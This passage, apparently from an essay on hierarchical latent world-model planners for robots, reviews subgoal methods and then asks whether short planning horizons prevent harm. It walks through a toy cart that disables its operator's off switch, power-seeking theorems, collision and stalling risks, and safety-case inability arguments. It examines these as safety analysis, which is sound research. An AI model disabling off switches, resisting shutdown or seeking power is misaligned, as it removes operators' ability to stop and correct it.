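Here $\hat z^{(1)}$ is the lower level's prediction, $E^{(2)}$ is the upper encoder, and $\hat z^{(2)}_1$ is the subgoal. If the upper level doesn't encode the position of the legs, the robot only has to reach the right place, with its legs in any pose.

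In Visual AntMaze, success rose from 18% with the flat planner to 73% with three levels, nearly twice the rate of the version with a shared latent space. To test the better distance without subgoals, Zhang and colleagues kept a flat planner but measured its distance to the goal in one of the upper latent spaces. Success was between 21% and 31%, depending on the model and the level, so the better distance alone accounts for only part of the gain.

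To measure the effect of subgoals directly, they also calculated how consistently the latent distance fell over time in expert recordings, on a scale where 1 means that it falls at every step and 0 means no trend. Across the four environments, the distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, and the distance to the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00. A greedy lower level needs this more consistent decrease.

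More levels don't always help. Adding a fourth level lowered success in Visual AntMaze to 63%, and even three levels did poorly in Push-T. The likely reason is a lack of long recordings. Each training clip has to fit within one episode, and Push-T episodes are so short that a three-level model could use only 58% as many training steps as the flat model, and a four-level model only 14%. The separate latent spaces also made little difference in Push-T, where everything moves at similar speeds, so the upper levels had little fast-changing detail to discard.

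H-JEPA's search still takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that H-JEPA's planner starts from 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and adjusts them 30 to 90 times. *WARP-JEPA* replaces these adjustments with a network that proposes plans in a single pass and keeps them close to recorded behaviour, much as Caselli and colleagues restricted their search.

### Subgoals from old recordings

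A planner can take its subgoals from recorded trajectories if similar ones are available. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the recordings used to train LeWorldModel. At each decision, the method searches for a stretch that starts with a frame like the current camera image and ends with one like the goal image, and whose length matches the estimated number of steps to the goal. The frame five steps into that stretch becomes the target, and CEM searches for actions that lead to it. The method needs no new training, but it needs the recordings and the estimate of steps to the goal. In the tests, that estimate came from the recording that supplied the goal image, but someone who gives a robot only a photograph of the goal would have to guess it.

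Changing only the target, from the final goal to retrieved subgoals, raised the average success rate from 9.2% to 59.8% on goals between 100 and 150 steps away in four simulated tasks. But much of this improvement came from the recordings. When the researchers replayed the actions from the best-matching recorded stretch, five at a time and with no prediction, success was 83.0%. Replay also did better on average after the starting position was disturbed, by 65.6% to 55.1%. Retrieved subgoals with CEM had a clear advantage only in Push-T, where they succeeded 69.5% of the time against 51.6% for replay, and 64.8% against 18.0% after a disturbance. Pushing a block depends on precise contact, so a recorded movement stops working when the pusher starts slightly out of place.

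In the same study, Liu and colleagues made the clearest count so far of planners that stall. They classed a failure as a stall if there was little relevant movement near the end of the attempt. When the planner was given the final goal in Push-T, 100 of 125 failures were stalls. All 89 successes with retrieved subgoals included a detour, in which the physical distance to the goal rose before it fell. Most failures in moving a cube were also stalls, but this wasn't true of the two tasks without objects.

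They also proved that the grid agent's trap can occur with smooth, continuous movement. In their example, a planner with perfect predictions and a perfect five-action search stays in place forever, but it reaches the goal when given six successive waypoints.

*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the number of steps. It links recorded frames into a network, joining frames that follow one another in a recording and frames from different recordings that look almost the same. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest path through the network from the current image to the goal, and the planner aims for a frame a few links ahead on that path. This resembles applying the Bellman equation repeatedly on the grid, with recorded frames in place of cells. For goals 200 steps away in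 a simulated maze, LeWorldModel's success rate rose from 13% to 85%.

For tasks with objects, Sakib and colleagues had to count jumps between recordings as longer than ordinary steps. Without this rule, the shortest paths in Push-T often jumped from one recording to another, and a typical jump moved the block by 22 pixels although no recorded push would have moved it there. The rule raised success for goals 150 steps away from 30% to 71%.

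Their measurements also bear on how much the arm and the cup each affect the latent distance. Using the planner that Terver and colleagues released, they placed a simulated arm and an object independently in nine tasks. Moving only the hand by 5 cm raised the latent distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target. When they replaced the learned predictions with an exact simulator, the planner still solved none of 72 episodes with the final image as its target, but it solved 65 when the target was a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead.

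*WA-JEPA* (An, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined Liu and colleagues' retrieval with a different lower level, a network that proposes actions, predicts their result and revises them. On three of the four tasks, this combination averaged 80.2%, compared with 77.6% for replaying the recorded actions. The gap was wider after a disturbance, at 66.3% compared with 55.2%.

### Subgoals from demonstrations, people and words

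*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the next subgoal from the current latent state. The network learns from successful Push-T demonstrations, using the state 25 steps later as the target, and doesn't require action labels. LeWorldModel then finds actions that lead to each predicted subgoal. For starts 75 steps from the end of a demonstration, success rose from 3.5% to 91.8%. From random starting positions it rose from zero to 82.4%, and 200 well-chosen demonstrations were enough for 76.2%.

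These scores are higher than HWM's, but the task is easier because every demonstration ends with the block in the same target position. The network therefore learns to reach only that goal and doesn't use a goal photograph. An operator who wanted the block somewhere else would need new demonstrations. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary and tested only Push-T.

A person can also supply the subgoals, as Assran and colleagues did with their extra images. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (Wang, Darrell and colleagues, 2026) made this easier for a model of a human body with a first-person view. A person or a search places up to four dots on the current image to show where the pelvis, head and hands should go, and a trained network turns the dots into a sequence of eight body movements. The search then chooses eight numbers instead of 384, and its plans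 ended 3.8 times closer to the intended pose, measured against recordings of real people. But each plan covers only two seconds, so somebody still has to decide the order of the stages in a longer task.

Subgoals help only if the lower level has a usable model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), giving the planner subgoals taken from five steps ahead in an expert's run raised success from 30% to 76%. In a related test, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8% of episodes. The paper describes obtaining such subgoals without an expert as an open problem.

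Language could take over part of the expert's role. A language model can list the stages of fetching a cup, but a latent planner would also need something to turn each stage into an image or latent state. Zhang and colleagues mention linking H-JEPA's upper levels to language as future work. Some controllers already take instructions in words, and HWM's researchers compared their planner with one, $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID. It was trained on far more data than their planner, and it placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%. Its performance depended on the wording of the instructions. It didn't respond to "platform" or "shelf" as intended, so the researchers put a plate at the destination and told it to put the cup on the plate.

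The methods differ mainly in what somebody has to provide beforehand:

| Source of subgoals | New training | Needed while planning | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Upper world model and action encoder | Goal image | One pick-and-place on a real arm |
| H-JEPA (Zhang and colleagues) | All levels together | Goal image | Simulated mazes and object tasks |
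| FF-JEPA (Masip and colleagues) | Subgoal predictor, from successful demonstrations | Current image only | Push-T, one fixed goal |
| Matching stretch of a recording (Liu and colleagues) | None | Goal image, recordings, number of steps | Simulated goals up to 150 steps away |
| Path through recorded frames (Sakib and colleagues) | None | Goal image, recordings | Simulated goals up to 400 steps away |
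| Hand-made images | None | A person who knows the stages | One pick-and-place on a real arm |

### How far the gain reaches

HWM extends the limit but does not remove it. Its upper level also plans with a finite horizon and a latent distance, so it can get stuck when every plan within its reach ends in a state that looks worse than the present one. In the grid, two codes of three moves each are just enough to get past the wall. If the wall were one cell longer at each end, the agent would need to look eight moves ahead, and the upper level would stall as the flat planner did unless it planned with a third code.

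For the real arm, the upper model learned from segments of at most four seconds, about long enough for one pick-and-place. The researchers didn't test longer tasks, such as clearing an object out of the way before fetching the cup. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet run H-JEPA on a physical robot. They compared its plans with recorded arm movements and found that adding a second level brought the plans closer to the human operator's movements.

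Success still falls as the goal gets farther away. HWM's success rate dropped from 89% to 61% in Push-T and from 100% to 83% in the mazes, and the paper reports a decline for every method it tested. One weakness it identifies is that the upper level chooses subgoals without information about whether the lower level can reach them. The paper suggests feeding that information into the upper level's search.

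In principle, developers can keep adding levels. In H-JEPA, the span of one step doubles with each level, from five simulator steps at the first to 40 at the fourth. But each level needs recordings long enough to show what happens over its span, and the Push-T models didn't have them. Sakib and colleagues join pieces of different recordings, so no single recording has to cover the whole route, though every part of the route still has to appear in at least one.

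## Which harmful actions does a short horizon prevent?

Subgoals and extra levels let a planner take detours that it would otherwise miss, including harmful ones, so it matters which harmful actions the short horizon was preventing. The case for treating it as an accidental safeguard has three premises:

1. Some drastic actions, such as disabling an off switch or gathering tools, help with the goal only later. While the machine carries them out, the scene comes to look no more like the goal photograph.
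2. The planner ranks plans only by the latent distance it predicts at the end of its horizon.
3. The benefit of the drastic action arrives after that.

If all three conditions hold, the drastic action cannot improve the score of any plan the planner evaluates, so the planner never selects it for its payoff.

Suppose a cart on a straight track is eight cells from its goal and moves one cell per step. An operator will stop it after five steps unless it first drives to a switch two cells behind it and spends one step disabling the switch. The cart's world model predicts all of this correctly. Driving straight ahead leaves the cart three cells short of the goal, even with a long horizon, because the operator stops it. If the cart disables the switch first, it is ten cells from the goal after three steps and $13-T$ cells away after $T$ steps. Disabling the switch therefore scores better than driving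 straight ahead only if the horizon is at least 11 steps.

More generally, let the operator stop the cart after $k$ steps and let the switch be $s$ cells behind it. If the cart has time to reach the switch, disabling it pays off within the horizon only when

$$T>k+2s+1.$$

The threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the goal. Each step the cart takes towards the goal raises the threshold by one, so replanning doesn't bring a short-horizon cart any closer to finding the detour.

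This threshold is different from the least sufficient horizon, which compares the best plan with staying put. The cart makes progress with a horizon of 1, but needs a much longer horizon before it has any reason to disable the switch. A planner could therefore be useful on direct tasks while looking too few steps ahead to choose this kind of drastic action. This is the most attractive version of the safeguard.

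But the threshold can be low. If the switch is right beside the cart and the operator will stop the cart after four steps, a horizon of 6 is enough. The flat planner on the real arm in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* also had a horizon of 6.

The second premise also fails if the cost encodes long-run value. If the cost equalled the true number of remaining steps, the cart would head for the switch even with a horizon of 1. It would also do so if given a subgoal that shows the switch disabled. The argument also doesn't cover accidents. An arm that sweeps across a table may hit the emergency stop or pull out a cable even if doing so doesn't lower the plan's cost.

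A planner may also leave an off switch alone because its world model contains nothing about off switches. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from four-second clips of robot arms, which are unlikely to show what happens after an operator reaches for the off switch. If such a planner never disables the switch, missing knowledge explains this at least as well as a short horizon does. More varied training data could supply that knowledge without changing the horizon.

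Where the argument holds, it may also limit other harm. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that a system which doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed the problem. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement in its timed tests, which gives an operator time to react. This helps against harm that builds up over many movements, but not against harm done during a single movement, such as breaking a glass.

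The horizon also excludes plans whose benefits come too late, whether or not they are harmful. Moving a vase before reaching past it is a detour too, and so is going round a person instead of straight at them. A planner that doesn't disable a switch because the benefit lies beyond its horizon may fail to take precautions for the same reason.

### Foresight in the theorems on power-seeking

Researchers have studied the first premise formally under the name *power-seeking*, which means gaining control or keeping options open because this helps with many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, analysed agents that act optimally and collect a reward in every state they visit. A *discount rate* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how far-sighted such an agent is, because a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. They define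 the power that a state $s$ gives the agent as an average over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

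In their main example, the agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state it can never leave. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in either of two states. In the left-hand room, it can settle in only one, or alternate between that state and another.

With $\gamma=0$, only the next state's reward counts. If every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, the left and right rooms are equally likely to be the better choice, as Turner and colleagues point out. Each of the three moves, including shutdown, is therefore best a third of the time. With $\gamma=1$, the agent maximises its long-run average reward, so the number of places where it can settle matters. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right-hand room is best 47% of the time, the left-hand room 29% and shutdown 24%. Looking further ahead makes shutdown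 the best choice less often, but the change is modest in an environment this small.

Turner and colleagues' theorems offer most support for power-seeking in far-sighted agents. Their result that agents tend to avoid shutdown applies at $\gamma=1$. They conjecture that, for $\gamma$ close to 1, agents also tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. A theorem on keeping options open covers every discount rate, but only where one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, a condition they call hard to satisfy. At $\gamma=0$, this theorem is satisfied even if agents split evenly between the two choices.

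All of this is consistent with a short horizon acting as a safeguard, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier agents might gather power that is useful in the short term, while far-sighted ones gather power that is useful in the long term. A short horizon may therefore change which kinds of power an agent seeks without stopping it from seeking power.

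A planning horizon is also stricter than a discount rate. With $\gamma=0.5$, a reward 20 steps ahead still counts for about a millionth of its value, so a large enough reward could decide the agent's choice. A planner with a horizon of 6 gives it no weight.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents act optimally, since no robot does. They call a decision-making method *retargetable* if changing its settings, for instance by swapping the rewards of two outcomes, can switch its choice from one group of outcomes to another. When one group is larger, a retargetable decision-maker chooses from that group under most settings, whether or not it is optimal.

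The relevant distinction for the horizon is between rewarding immediate actions and rewarding distant outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has five possible first actions and is assumed to die unless it climbs down. A procedure that rewards the first action directly will choose one of the other four under most assignments of reward, so the player tends to die. If the procedure instead rewards what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, the player tends to survive and leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability over actions as "less concerning, but also less practically useful".

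A latent planner with a horizon of 1 closely resembles the first procedure. It scores predicted states, but only those one movement away.

Turner and Tadepalli also come close to describing an accidental safeguard. They say the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were not dangerous because they could not learn sufficiently complex sequences of actions. One of their examples is DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015 that never left the game's first room, so no change of reward could direct it to the rooms beyond. Similarly, none of the goal photographs in the pick-and-place tests could get the flat planner to deliver the cup. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. The hierarchical planner's success with the cup is an improvement of this kind, and it makes both harmful and harmless targets reachable.

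In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) proved under simplifying assumptions that an agent that learns a goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. V-JEPA 2-AC receives its goal as a photograph after training, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this type show little about danger. They count how many ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states would favour a given choice. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the list of options doesn't make it more likely either.

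He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same counting argument then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers could easily make them harmless. But a sophisticated agent might treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not good evidence about what agents do.

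Thorstad's objection weakens the reassuring result as well as the alarming one, because the even odds at $\gamma=0$ also come from averaging over rewards. They don't show that any particular short-sighted machine is harmless. A latent planner's cost function is known, so there is no need to average. If pushing somebody's hand aside lowers the latent distance at the next step, a horizon of 1 is enough for the planner to do it.

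Tarsney had already replied to a 2024 paper by Thorstad and a related argument by Dmitri Gallow in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its goals. He expects the idea to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

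Tarsney's framework assumes an agent that compares its choices by the final outcomes they can lead to, however many decisions lie in between. A planner that looks six steps ahead and compares latent states doesn't do this. His partial defence therefore gives no reason to expect power-seeking from a planner below the threshold, and no assurance about its other actions.

### Harm on the direct path

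A short horizon does not prevent collisions. The flat planner could open or close a drawer with a straight push or pull, and the same movements could push a glass off a table or press a cupboard door against someone's fingers. If the shortest path to the goal passes through a fragile object, a planner can break the object without planning more than one movement ahead.

A short horizon can even make an agent more likely to knock over an object in its path, because going round the object is a detour. If a row of five glasses replaces the wall in the earlier grid, the agent can walk straight through the row from (1,0) to (4,0), but it knocks over one glass on the way. The goal image shows every glass standing, and a fallen glass adds 2 to the score.

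| Horizon | Best plan | Score | Effect on the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Stay | 3 | None |
| 3–6 | Walk through the row | 2 | One falls |
| 7 | Go round | 1.41 | None |
| 8 | Go round | 1 | None |
| 9 or more | Go round | 0 | None |

Lengthening the horizon first makes this planner more harmful and then less so. With the shortest horizons, the agent stalls and breaks no glasses. With a slightly longer horizon, it can plan far enough to get through the row of glasses but not far enough to go round it, so it breaks a glass. With a horizon of 7 or more steps, it goes round the row.

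The pattern depends on how much a fallen glass changes the score. If it adds only 0.5, the agent walks through the row with every horizon from 1 to 8, so stalling doesn't protect the glasses. If it adds 3 or more, the agent never knocks a glass over. If the goal image doesn't show the glasses at all, the agent has no reason to go round them, even with a very long horizon. A real encoder might produce any of these cases, since nobody sets the penalty for a fallen glass directly.

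A hand in the way gets no special protection, since the cost has no term for people.

### Effects that arrive after the horizon

Some harm begins with a movement that looks harmless when the planner scores it. Suppose an arm is 20 units of latent distance from its goal. On the fast route, it covers 5 units per step but nudges a bottle in the first step. On the careful route, it covers 4 units per step and touches nothing. The nudged bottle rolls towards the edge of the table and falls off in the fourth step. The goal image shows the bottle upright on the table, so its absence adds 6 units to the distance. For simplicity, the rolling adds nothing.

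| Horizon | Fast route | Careful route | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 16 | Fast |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | Fast |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | Fast |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Careful |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | Careful |

The planner chooses the route that loses the bottle when its horizon is 3 or less, but with a horizon of 4 or 5 it predicts the fall and takes the careful route.

Replanning can make up for a movement that falls short, but it doesn't save the bottle. A planner with a horizon of 3 can predict the fall at its second decision, when the bottle is already rolling. Unless the arm can catch it, every remaining plan includes the same 6 units, so those units no longer affect the choice.

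V-JEPA 2-AC might not predict the fall even then. Assran and colleagues encode each video frame separately, and their planning formula starts from the current frame and the gripper's position. A single frame doesn't show whether a bottle is rolling or lying still.

Turner and colleagues' work on power-seeking includes a related example, in which a robot moves through a room with a vase. Their theorem on keeping options open suggests that optimal agents tend not to break the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures. Far-sighted agents may avoid irreversible damage for the same reason that they may avoid shutdown. An agent that considers only the next state has no such reason to spare the vase.

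This protection is limited too. An agent that keeps the vase intact because it might be useful will still break it for a large enough reward. A longer horizon includes later consequences in the planner's comparison, but it doesn't make the planner's cost function match what the operator cares about.

### Harm from standing still

A planner that stalls can also do harm, depending on where the robot stops and what it is holding. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described one version of this, the *freezing robot problem*, in mobile robots that move through crowds. When a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Frozone* (2020) shows a robot that halts or oscillates indefinitely because its collision-avoidance software calculates that every velocity might lead to a collision.

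*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that researchers have applied the definition too narrowly, only to crowds so dense that the robot stops completely. It cites one study in which performance became three times worse as density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot didn't stop completely until the density reached 0.55. At lower densities, the same problem can appear as excessive caution, such as a self-driving car that creeps across a junction. It can also appear as aggression, when a robot merges too quickly into a stream of pedestrians.

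These robots stop because they have a rule against collisions and their predictions leave no path that satisfies it. A latent planner has no such rule, so its stalling is not a safety precaution. If somebody moves an object and opens a direct route, the arm may start moving at once, even if a person has just reached into that space.

Stopping can have similar consequences, though. A delivery robot that stalls in a doorway may block people trying to leave the building. A robot arm that stalls while moving a hot pan keeps holding it where the movement ended.

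Holding a load also carries a risk that accumulates over time. Every action V-JEPA 2-AC plans includes how far to open or close the gripper, so an arm that appears idle still gets a new grip command each time it plans. If each command had a 1% chance of loosening the grip enough to drop the load, the chance of a drop within 100 commands would be 63%. The 1% is made up, but any constant risk per command accumulates this way if nothing ends the attempt.

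Stalling can also involve continued or repeated contact. In Terver and colleagues' simulation, an arm stopped making progress but stayed pressed against a wall. A real arm would have kept applying force. A planner whose model wrongly predicts that a stuck box will slide may push the box again at every decision.

Getting a frozen robot moving again can be more dangerous than leaving it where it is. One improvised remedy is to send the robot along an essentially arbitrary path through the crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) warns that such evasive paths are often dangerous. An engineer who used random movements to get a stalled latent planner moving would take a similar risk, without a collision rule to reject the worst movements.

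Better prediction may not prevent freezing either. The same paper reports an argument that a robot that could predict every pedestrian's path perfectly would still freeze if it had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. A latent planner trained on recordings of a robot arm working alone would probably lack such a model.

### What limits force and speed

In the real-arm tests of V-JEPA 2-AC, the cap of about 13 cm per movement probably did more than the short horizon to limit direct collisions. With a horizon of 6, the planner could plan to move the gripper up to 78 cm, but the arm would still move at most 13 cm before the camera took a new image. With a horizon of 1 and no cap, nothing in the planner would have prevented the arm from sweeping across the table in one movement.

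A limit of 13 cm per movement still allows the arm to knock over a glass. It also doesn't limit the arm's speed, which depends on the controller that carries out the planner's commands. If each movement took a quarter of a second, the interval between frames in the training clips, a 13 cm movement would have an average speed of about half a metre per second.

The force also depends on the controller that carries out the planner's action. Assran and colleagues used operational space control, which calculates the motor torques needed to bring the gripper to a target position. Such a controller can behave roughly like a spring pulling the gripper towards the target. With a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, a gripper commanded to move 13 cm into a rigid shelf would press on it with 39 newtons, about the weight of 4 kg. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the same command would produce 130 newtons.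 The planner's action would be identical at both of these example stiffnesses.

The robot arm in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* converted each planned gripper movement into changes in its joint angles. Two planners with the same horizon can therefore press on a blocked object with quite different force, depending on the software that converts their plans into joint movements.

Assran and colleagues also used *blocking control*, in which the system waits for one movement to finish before it sends the next. This gives an observer a chance to intervene between movements. But a gripper pressed against a shelf can't finish its movement, so it keeps pressing until the controller abandons the movement.

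Tightening the movement limit to soften collisions could make some of them more likely, unless the horizon grows to match. If each action may cover only half the distance, a detour takes twice as many steps and may no longer fit within the horizon. In the grid with the glasses, an agent with a horizon of 7 goes round the row. If its steps were half as long, the same horizon would cover only about three and a half of the original steps, and the agent would walk through the row.

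The published results for these arms can't show how much protection the horizon gives. Assran and colleagues report success rates and, for reaching, how close the gripper came to its goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares flat and hierarchical planners by success rate and planning time. A trial in which the arm delivers a cup can count as a success even if the arm pushed something else aside on the way.

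The tasks gave little opportunity for drastic action. With a cup, a box and a drawer on the table, disabling something would have had no obvious benefit, even for a long-horizon planner, so the fact that the flat planner didn't do it isn't evidence that a short horizon is a safeguard. A proper test would run the same arm with several horizons and record contact forces and displaced objects in every run, including the successful ones. Some scenes would need a fragile object on the direct route. Others would need an obstacle to the goal that the arm could remove by a drastic action whose benefit comes after a known delay, as with the cart's switch. The researchers could then predict the horizon at which the behaviour should change.

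## Could anyone rely on a short horizon for safety?

Suppose someone runs such a test on the cart described earlier and finds that it leaves the off switch alone at every horizon up to 10. An operator could trust the cart to stay short-sighted because it has never managed a detour, but would need evidence that nothing will remove this weakness. Alternatively, the operator could lock the horizon at 10, which would require a way to stop anyone from raising it.

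No published author appears to defend the stalling of V-JEPA 2-AC or DINO-WM as a safeguard, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* treats it only as a defect. Someone could argue for relying on it, but they would have to use arguments from work on other systems.

### What an inability argument has to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six industries in the UK use them, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how AI developers could write one. An *inability argument* is the kind that fits a weak planner. It claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if someone removed every restriction on it. It has six premises:

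1. A red team, whose members play the attacker, has listed the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed harmless *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real thing.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers train it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
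5. The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it during use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with the users and the system itself.

Fetching a cup is a natural proxy task for a robot arm, because fetching a knife requires the same detour. In tests described in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, V-JEPA 2-AC failed this task in every run when given only the final image. It usually succeeded, without further training, when it was also given a manually prepared photograph of the grasp. The third premise is therefore false for this task, and a developer who tested with only the final image might have wrongly concluded that the arm could not fetch anything.

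Clymer and colleagues use *scaffolding* to mean software that people add around a model, and they warn that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. Subgoals play the same role for a planner, and people can soon find sources of subgoals that a red team did not test. Assran and colleagues published V-JEPA 2-AC in 2025, and by the following year other researchers had supplied subgoals from a second world model, from old recordings and from a graph of recorded frames.

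The cup result doesn't prove that the arm could disable an off switch. Its world model may contain nothing about switches, and a developer could base an inability argument on that instead of on the short horizon. That argument would depend on the training data, so the developer would have to show that the arm still fails after training on recordings of people using switches. There is a simpler argument for very large harms. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An arm bolted to a table is unlikely to cause one, whatever its horizon, because its reach and strength are limited.

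They also recommend a *margin of safety*, meaning evidence that the system is far from being able to do the dangerous task. With a horizon of 6, the cart seems to have a comfortable margin, since disabling the switch is worthwhile only with a horizon of at least 11. But if an engineer adds an upper level that plans two steps of six moves each, the cart plans 12 moves ahead and the margin is gone, even though neither level predicts more than six steps. A margin for these planners would therefore have to be stated in seconds or physical moves.

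A developer who controls the whole system could instead make a *control argument*, which relies on restrictions such as a locked subgoal input. Clymer and colleagues note that this requires keeping the model's weights secure. The weights of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel can no longer be secured, because their developers have released trained versions to which anyone can add subgoals.

Even when an inability argument holds now, it tends to fail as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments based on capability tests as strong evidence for today's systems but weak for very powerful ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments and later ones will need something else, because systems will eventually cross the capability thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops an inability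 argument for cyber risk, where developers can at least test for specific abilities. For a latent planner, the tests also have to cover the software around the model.

### What a valid test would have to vary

At least four settings can turn a planner that fails into one that succeeds.

| What to vary | Why a single setting can mislead |
|---|---|
| Horizon | A longer one can reveal a detour, but it can also make the search fail. LeWorldModel did best on distant Push-T goals with the shortest horizon tested. |
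| Search budget | In the grid with the wall, 800 random draws find the way round 10% of the time and 8,000 draws find it 64% of the time. |
| Cost | In TwoRoom, a learned step count raised success from 7.0% to 96.7% with the same world model. |
| Subgoals | The flat planner on the real arm never fetched the cup with only the final image, but usually did when it also had a hand-made photograph of the grasp. |

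Testing a longer horizon and an added subgoal separately would miss a combination that works. With a horizon of 2 and only the final goal, the grid agent stays where it is. With a horizon of 1 and (3,2) as a subgoal, it gets stuck at (1,2). With both the subgoal and a horizon of 2, it can get past the wall.

Three settings for each of the four factors give 81 combinations. With ten scenes and five runs per scene, that makes 4,050 attempts. At 18 movements per attempt and 16 seconds of planning per movement, the planning alone would take 324 hours, or almost two weeks, and longer horizons would add to this. A simulator would be faster, but then somebody would have to show that the simulated failures carry over to the real arm.

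Even this would be weak evidence of safety. If repeated runs of a scene have the same outcome, each combination has only ten independent results. As with the ten pick-and-place pairs, zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a whole period of use. By the same calculation, showing that the probability of harm in even a single attempt is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 different scenes without harm. Smaller harms may justify a looser standard, but a few dozen failed attempts don't show that a planner can't cause harm.

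### Developers are paid to remove the limit

Someone who buys a robot arm wants it to fetch the cup. A limit on the arm's force still lets it do that, but a planner that can't take detours doesn't. The inability to take detours provides the protection and also makes the product fail, so the improvements customers pay for weaken the protection. Removing it may not require more computation, since the hierarchical planner needed less than the flat one for the same success rate. Users have the same incentive as developers to remove it, and all they need is a camera and an idea of what the next stage should look like.

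The best reply is that technical obstacles may keep planning horizons short for some time, whatever developers want. Planning is slow, errors in world models accumulate, and long robot recordings are scarce. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that the diversity of the training data limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world. The team expects that no robot deployment in the foreseeable future will produce as much manipulation data as the internet supplies in images and video.

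That is plausible for tasks that last many minutes, but much less so for a single pick-and-place, which the hierarchical planner learned from about 130 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The Shanghai team's own answer to scarcity is to extract physical knowledge from internet video, as V-JEPA 2's encoder already does. Slow planning also offers little protection, because the network that Nguyen and colleagues trained chooses actions without search. An operator might reasonably expect the limit to persist for a particular long task, but would have to keep checking the research to know whether it still held.

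### Limiting foresight on purpose

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called restricting a system's mental abilities or its access to information *stunting*. It is one of his methods of *capability control*, which limit what a system can do rather than what it is motivated to do. According to a summary published by the IEET, a technology think tank, he argued that people would have to apply such methods before a system became superintelligent. Locking a planner's horizon would be a mild form of stunting.

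Bostrom also thought it hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, as a reader points out in *Superintelligence 13*, an online discussion of his book. This difficulty applies to robot arms. According to the discussion's notes, stunting may also only delay the problem. With the cart, the right amount of stunting is easy to calculate because the position of the switch and the time of the shutdown are known. In a kitchen, a horizon short enough to rule out one drastic action may still be too long to rule out another.

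In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. An agent that maximises reward over a long time has an incentive to stop people from ever withholding it. Tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive in a sufficiently capable agent, because the agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was free to act.

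On a 2024 Center for AI Policy podcast, the host read Cohen their definition of a long-term planning agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better "over a long time horizon". Cohen suggested using training compute as a rough proxy for capability. He accepted that the rule would also stop some harmless systems, and he wanted governments to relax it once researchers knew how to build such agents safely. A tabletop arm that plans a few seconds ahead falls far short of the agents he has in mind.

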